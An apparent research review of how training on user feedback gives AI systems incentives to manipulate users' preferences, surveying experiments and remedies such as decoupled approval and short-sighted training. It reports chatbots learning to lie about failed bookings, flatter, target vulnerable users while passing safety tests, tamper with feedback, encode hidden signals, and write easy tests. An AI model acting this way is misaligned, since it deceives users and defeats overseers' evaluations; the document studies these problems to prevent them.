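The standard doesn't remove the incentive problem either. If raters judge whether a conversation met it, the AI can earn reward by influencing the raters. A good assistant also still has to learn what each user wants, and if a developer scores it on that learning, it can again score better by making those wants easier to predict.

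### Paying for better thinking

An objective that is indifferent to all influence gives an assistant no reason to help someone think better. Suppose a user believes that plan A will lower their bills with probability 0.9, when the true probability is 0.5. Explaining the mistake would take time, which lowers the assistant's score by 0.1. If the objective fixes the user's preference at what it was before the explanation, the assistant's expected score is 6.40 if it says nothing and 6.30 if it explains, so it leaves the mistake uncorrected.

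The principal could add a separate reward for correcting the user's beliefs. *Constructive Alignment* suggests measuring errors in people's forecasts with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Under the quadratic penalty, the user's expected penalty is 0.41 before the explanation and 0.25 after it. If the assistant receives the 0.16 reduction as its reward, explaining is worth the time.

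That reward brings back a form of the predictability gain. If the assistant could make sure the bills fell, perhaps by arranging a temporary discount, the user's expected penalty would drop from 0.41 to 0.01 with no improvement in their understanding. The principal would do better to test the user on facts the assistant can't alter, such as the terms of the two contracts, and to pick the questions after the conversation. Asking about both plans would also give the assistant a reason to describe both. Even so, this kind of test rewards knowledge but not helping someone work out what matters to them, because there is no list of correct answers to check that against.

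How much influence to reward therefore depends on what the system is for. A shopping recommender loses little by being indifferent to its influence on users, who mostly want to find things they already like. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have a tutor or a therapy chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* would compare an AI tutor's effect on a student with a human tutor's effect rather than with no teaching, and would require stronger guarantees from systems that are more persistent and personal. It also concedes that if someone's preferences come from addiction, requiring an AI to leave them as they would have been without it may protect the addiction.

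Carroll and colleagues see no way to avoid such judgements. A developer who accepts only changes that every version of the person would welcome will often have to do nothing. Allowing any other changes means deciding which are acceptable and risking being wrong. If inaction is the only policy that no version objects to, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

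## Do trained systems act on these incentives, and do changes to training stop them?

An objective determines which behaviour earns reward, but a trained system may never discover that behaviour, or discover it only after the developer changes the training method. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* therefore distinguishes three properties of an incentive. It is *present* if influence would raise the learner's score, *revealed* if the learner would tend to learn the influential behaviour given enough capacity and practice, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. The condition on V(x) covers only whether the incentive is present.

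### Influence without a gradient

As with forecasts, training that treats recorded responses as fixed data gives a model no gradient towards changing the people who responded. But reinforcement learning can favour influence, because the reward for each output includes its effect on the user. Suppose an assistant pushes plan A in one conversation in 100 by chance, and each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its reward. With the earlier satisfaction rewards of 9.55 for the push and 6.40 for the neutral presentation, the odds of a push grow by a factor of 1.49 per round. After 12 rounds, the assistant pushes plan A in most conversations.

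Choosing between finished models can also favor influence on users. A company that tests two recommenders and keeps the one with more clicks may be keeping the one that changed its users more, even if neither learned from those changes. A model may also keep a behavior that one task rewarded when it moves to a task that doesn't reward it.

### Simulated learners that change their own data

In the simplest experiment in *Hidden Incentives*, a learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if its prediction for the second number exceeded 0.5, the first number would be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the first number fully predictable in the next round.

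Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never learned to make the first number predictable. Adding *population-based training* meant running many learners in parallel and regularly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, learners then often did learn to make the first number predictable, and comparing learners frequently made this more likely.

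A second experiment showed that training learners to maximise only the current round's reward doesn't guarantee that they will ignore later rewards. One action reduced the current round's reward by 0.5 and added 1 to the next round's, so the learners should have avoided it. Population-based training again produced many learners that took it. Q-learning without a population did too in three of five runs, with the learner taking the action 80–90% of the time. A Q-learner usually repeats its previous action, so it tends to receive the delayed reward while taking the same action again, and it attributes the reward to the wrong round.

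The researchers also simulated a news recommender. By design, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the audience faster. Among recommenders more than 60% accurate, those trained with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it.

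The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so if one learner makes a group of users easier to predict, the next learner gets the benefit. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the two small experiments, but it didn't work well in the recommender.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes could drift towards regions where their choices were less random. A recommender could get more engagement from users once they became more predictable. The researchers compared a recommender that looked one step ahead with one that planned over a whole sequence of recommendations. They then retrained the second with two extra reward terms, one that valued users' choices by their initial preferences and one that valued them by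 the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unmodified long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, by changing users' tastes to ones that would have given their original selves nothing. The extra terms reduced engagement by about 30% but raised the total of the three measures from 6.33 to 16.05. Part of that improvement is automatic, since the retrained recommender was optimising those measures.

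A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a recommender on a model of users learned from recorded choices. Its total was 15.52, nearly as high as when the recommender was trained using users' actual preferences. Estimates from the learned model were too high for the unmodified recommender, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still lower than for the modified one.

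This remedy reduces both gains, but the recommender still has some incentive to influence people by keeping their preferences from changing. People choose according to their current tastes, so their choices score better by their initial preferences if those preferences haven't changed. The researchers didn't want a system that keeps preferences static, and they combined several measures partly to avoid relying on any one definition of a good outcome.

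### Language models trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn to exploit its users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. The chatbot could discover a manipulative reply only by producing one at random, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The conversations covered four situations:

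- In therapy-style chats, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to give it.
- When a booking failed, the chatbot learned to claim that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

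Only the smoking case clearly involves the satisfaction gain. The simulated users started out undecided, and those who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up was unrealistic. In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot mostly learned to please users by appealing to wishes they already had.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and exploit them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A safety test on 1,000 typical users would include only about 20 of them, so the average result could look reassuring. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change even when every user in training had rewarded harmful replies.

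The researchers added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but training still rewarded the booking assistant for avoiding bad ratings. It stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to raise doubts about the trip.

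A chatbot that learned harmful habits on one kind of problem usually also showed them on related problems, and often in quite different conversations. Results were similar for Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Simulated ratings can't establish how real users would respond. But the favourable ratings in *Who's in Charge?* came from real conversations with Claude, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to simulations.

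### What happens if the model can't tell users apart

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiding information about users prevents targeting. They used a training set-up for empathetic chatbots in which a language model plays each user and its emotional reaction is the reward. Some of the simulated users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from 0 to 50%, then tested the chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on who was at fault.

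Before training, the model told 34% of the people at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the figure rose by 3.1 points according to one AI judge and 4.4 according to another. The chatbots could still tell who was at fault about as well as before, but they became more willing to take anyone's side. Asking for honesty made little difference. Endorsement rose by 11 points among people at fault who asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 among those who made no request.

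When Zhang and colleagues told the chatbot each user's goal during training, it learned to flatter selectively. It took the side of validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most other people. Hiding users' goals therefore spread the flattery across everyone without removing the reward for it. For the same reason, making assistants forget their users wouldn't by itself stop the flattery.

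Both experiments measured what the chatbots said. Neither followed real people to find out whether their preferences changed.

### How much influence is available?

The simulated users changed as the researchers had programmed or prompted them to, so experiments with real people give a better idea of what a trained system could gain by influencing them. For *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as canvassers from a fundraising firm. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

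Those participants had agreed to a conversation designed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. Some of the 3,160 participants received a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes/no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

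If a push towards plan A had effects of those sizes, the satisfaction gain would be 0.09 for covert persuasion and 1.89 for an open conversation, compared with 3.15 for the push in the running example. Starting from a probability of 0.6, the log score would rise by about 0.004 and 0.19, respectively. The smaller effect would also be hard to detect in training. A developer comparing pushed and unpushed users would need about 4,800 people in each group for a 1-point difference to equal its standard error, but only about nine for a 21-point difference.

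A service with millions of users could still detect 1-point effects. The covert chatbot also had to wait for people to mention the policy, while a shopping assistant discusses the user's options in every conversation. A system trained on results could look for the subjects and methods that work best, or persuade openly. But people can leave a conversation when a chatbot tries to persuade them, which is why Velez and colleagues think survey experiments exaggerate the danger. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies have not appeared in real politics.

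Training on ratings could still favour misleading persuasion when it occurs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative. Telling the model to say only accurate things made it much less effective at promoting the theory.

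A model's ability to influence people is different from its tendency to do so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately, in conversations about public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested whether assistants manipulate vulnerable customers and found that the tendency varied widely between models. Across five test conditions, GPT-6.1-sol pushed customers 1.4% to 2.1% of the time, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 16.1% to 95.3% of the time.

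### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant could gain by making the user rate everything highly or want simpler things. Under the paper's remedy, *decoupled approval*, the system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the user to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

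Suppose a user would normally rate the neutral presentation 1 and the push 0, but being pushed improves their mood and adds 2 to any rating they then give. Under ordinary training, the neutral presentation gets a rating of 1 and the push gets 2, so training favours the push. With decoupled approval, let p be the probability that the assistant pushes. The average rating is 1 + 2p when the user is asked about the neutral presentation and 2p when asked about the push. The neutral presentation therefore scores 1 higher for any p, and training favours it.

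The general proof works in the same way. Let k be the action the system asks about, δ(k) its honest rating, and c the distortion caused by the action the system takes. Write π(k) for the probability of choosing k. The average training update is

E[(δ(k) + c)∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k)∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

The last term factors into two averages because the system draws the two actions independently. The average of ∇log π(k) is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1. The distortion therefore does not affect the average update.

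Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's feedback, so the agent could tamper with it by moving a block. Return here means the true reward for apples.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
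| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning from feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which often escaped detection. Scoring each action by immediate approval prevented most of the tampering, and decoupling reduced it to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. A second decoupled version, based on Q-learning, still tampered in 12% of episodes, compared with 26% without decoupling.

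The method requires someone to judge actions that the system hasn't taken and foresee their long-term effects. In the experiment, the approval came from a network that had already learned the task with access to the true rewards. The agents practised for roughly 100 million steps, and human approval would be less accurate and more expensive.

For preference learning, the assumption about the distortion is a bigger problem. The proof assumes that influence changes every rating by the same amount, as a good mood might, but a change in taste raises only some ratings. Suppose being pushed makes the user like it, adding 2 to ratings of the push and nothing to other ratings. If the assistant pushes with probability p, the push then has an average rating of 2p, while the neutral presentation still has 1. Training therefore discourages pushing if the assistant starts out pushing less than half the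 time, and encourages it if the assistant starts out pushing more often. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method may still work when such self-promoting actions are rare enough, which fits this example, but they didn't prove it.

Decoupled approval can therefore remove the reward for making someone rate more generously, but not always the reward for changing what they like. It doesn't address the reward that a system scored on forecast accuracy gets for making people more predictable.

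### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Decoupling deals with distortions of the current rating. A system may also influence someone now so as to earn more later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that motive by training the system to maximise only its immediate reward. A system trained this way might never learn to plan, so an overseer adds a second reward for how useful each action seems likely to be. The system chooses the action with the highest

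immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The overseer must base approval on a prediction, not on what later happens. The system then learns long plans only if the overseer can see why each step helps.

In the earlier two-month example, a push lowers the first month's reward by 0.5 and raises the second month's expected reward by 3.15. If the developer optimises each month separately, the push only reduces reward, unless the overseer approves of it. The same applies to a forecaster that could make next month's preference easier to predict. The method therefore removes both gains when they arrive in a later step, but not when the system influences the user and collects the reward in the same step.

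Farquhar and colleagues tested short-sighted training on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests. With short-sighted training, the model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate tests.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made the loan decision from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances favourably for one nationality and unfavourably for another, so the summary encoded the nationality without stating it. Short-sighted training prevented this, even though the overseer's reward was the same.

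The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on results. They let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and rewarded the summary according to the copy's decision. The system quickly learned to influence the copy. A developer would create a similar problem by judging an assistant's advice on how satisfied users later said they were, because the advice could have changed their preferences.

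In the third task, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could block a camera and get credit for two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original researchers' data that agents cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after training with the short-sighted method. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run with this model also had no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Too little training may explain the poor performance, because Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, while the original runs had about a million.

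Even with enough practice, the method misses good strategies that the overseer can't understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and suggested keeping it for more capable ones whose plans people can't check. They also warned that the method can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply can earn its reward immediately. In the therapy conversations that Williams and colleagues simulated, the chatbot gave a single reply and the user rated it immediately, so a shorter horizon would not have changed the chatbot's incentive.
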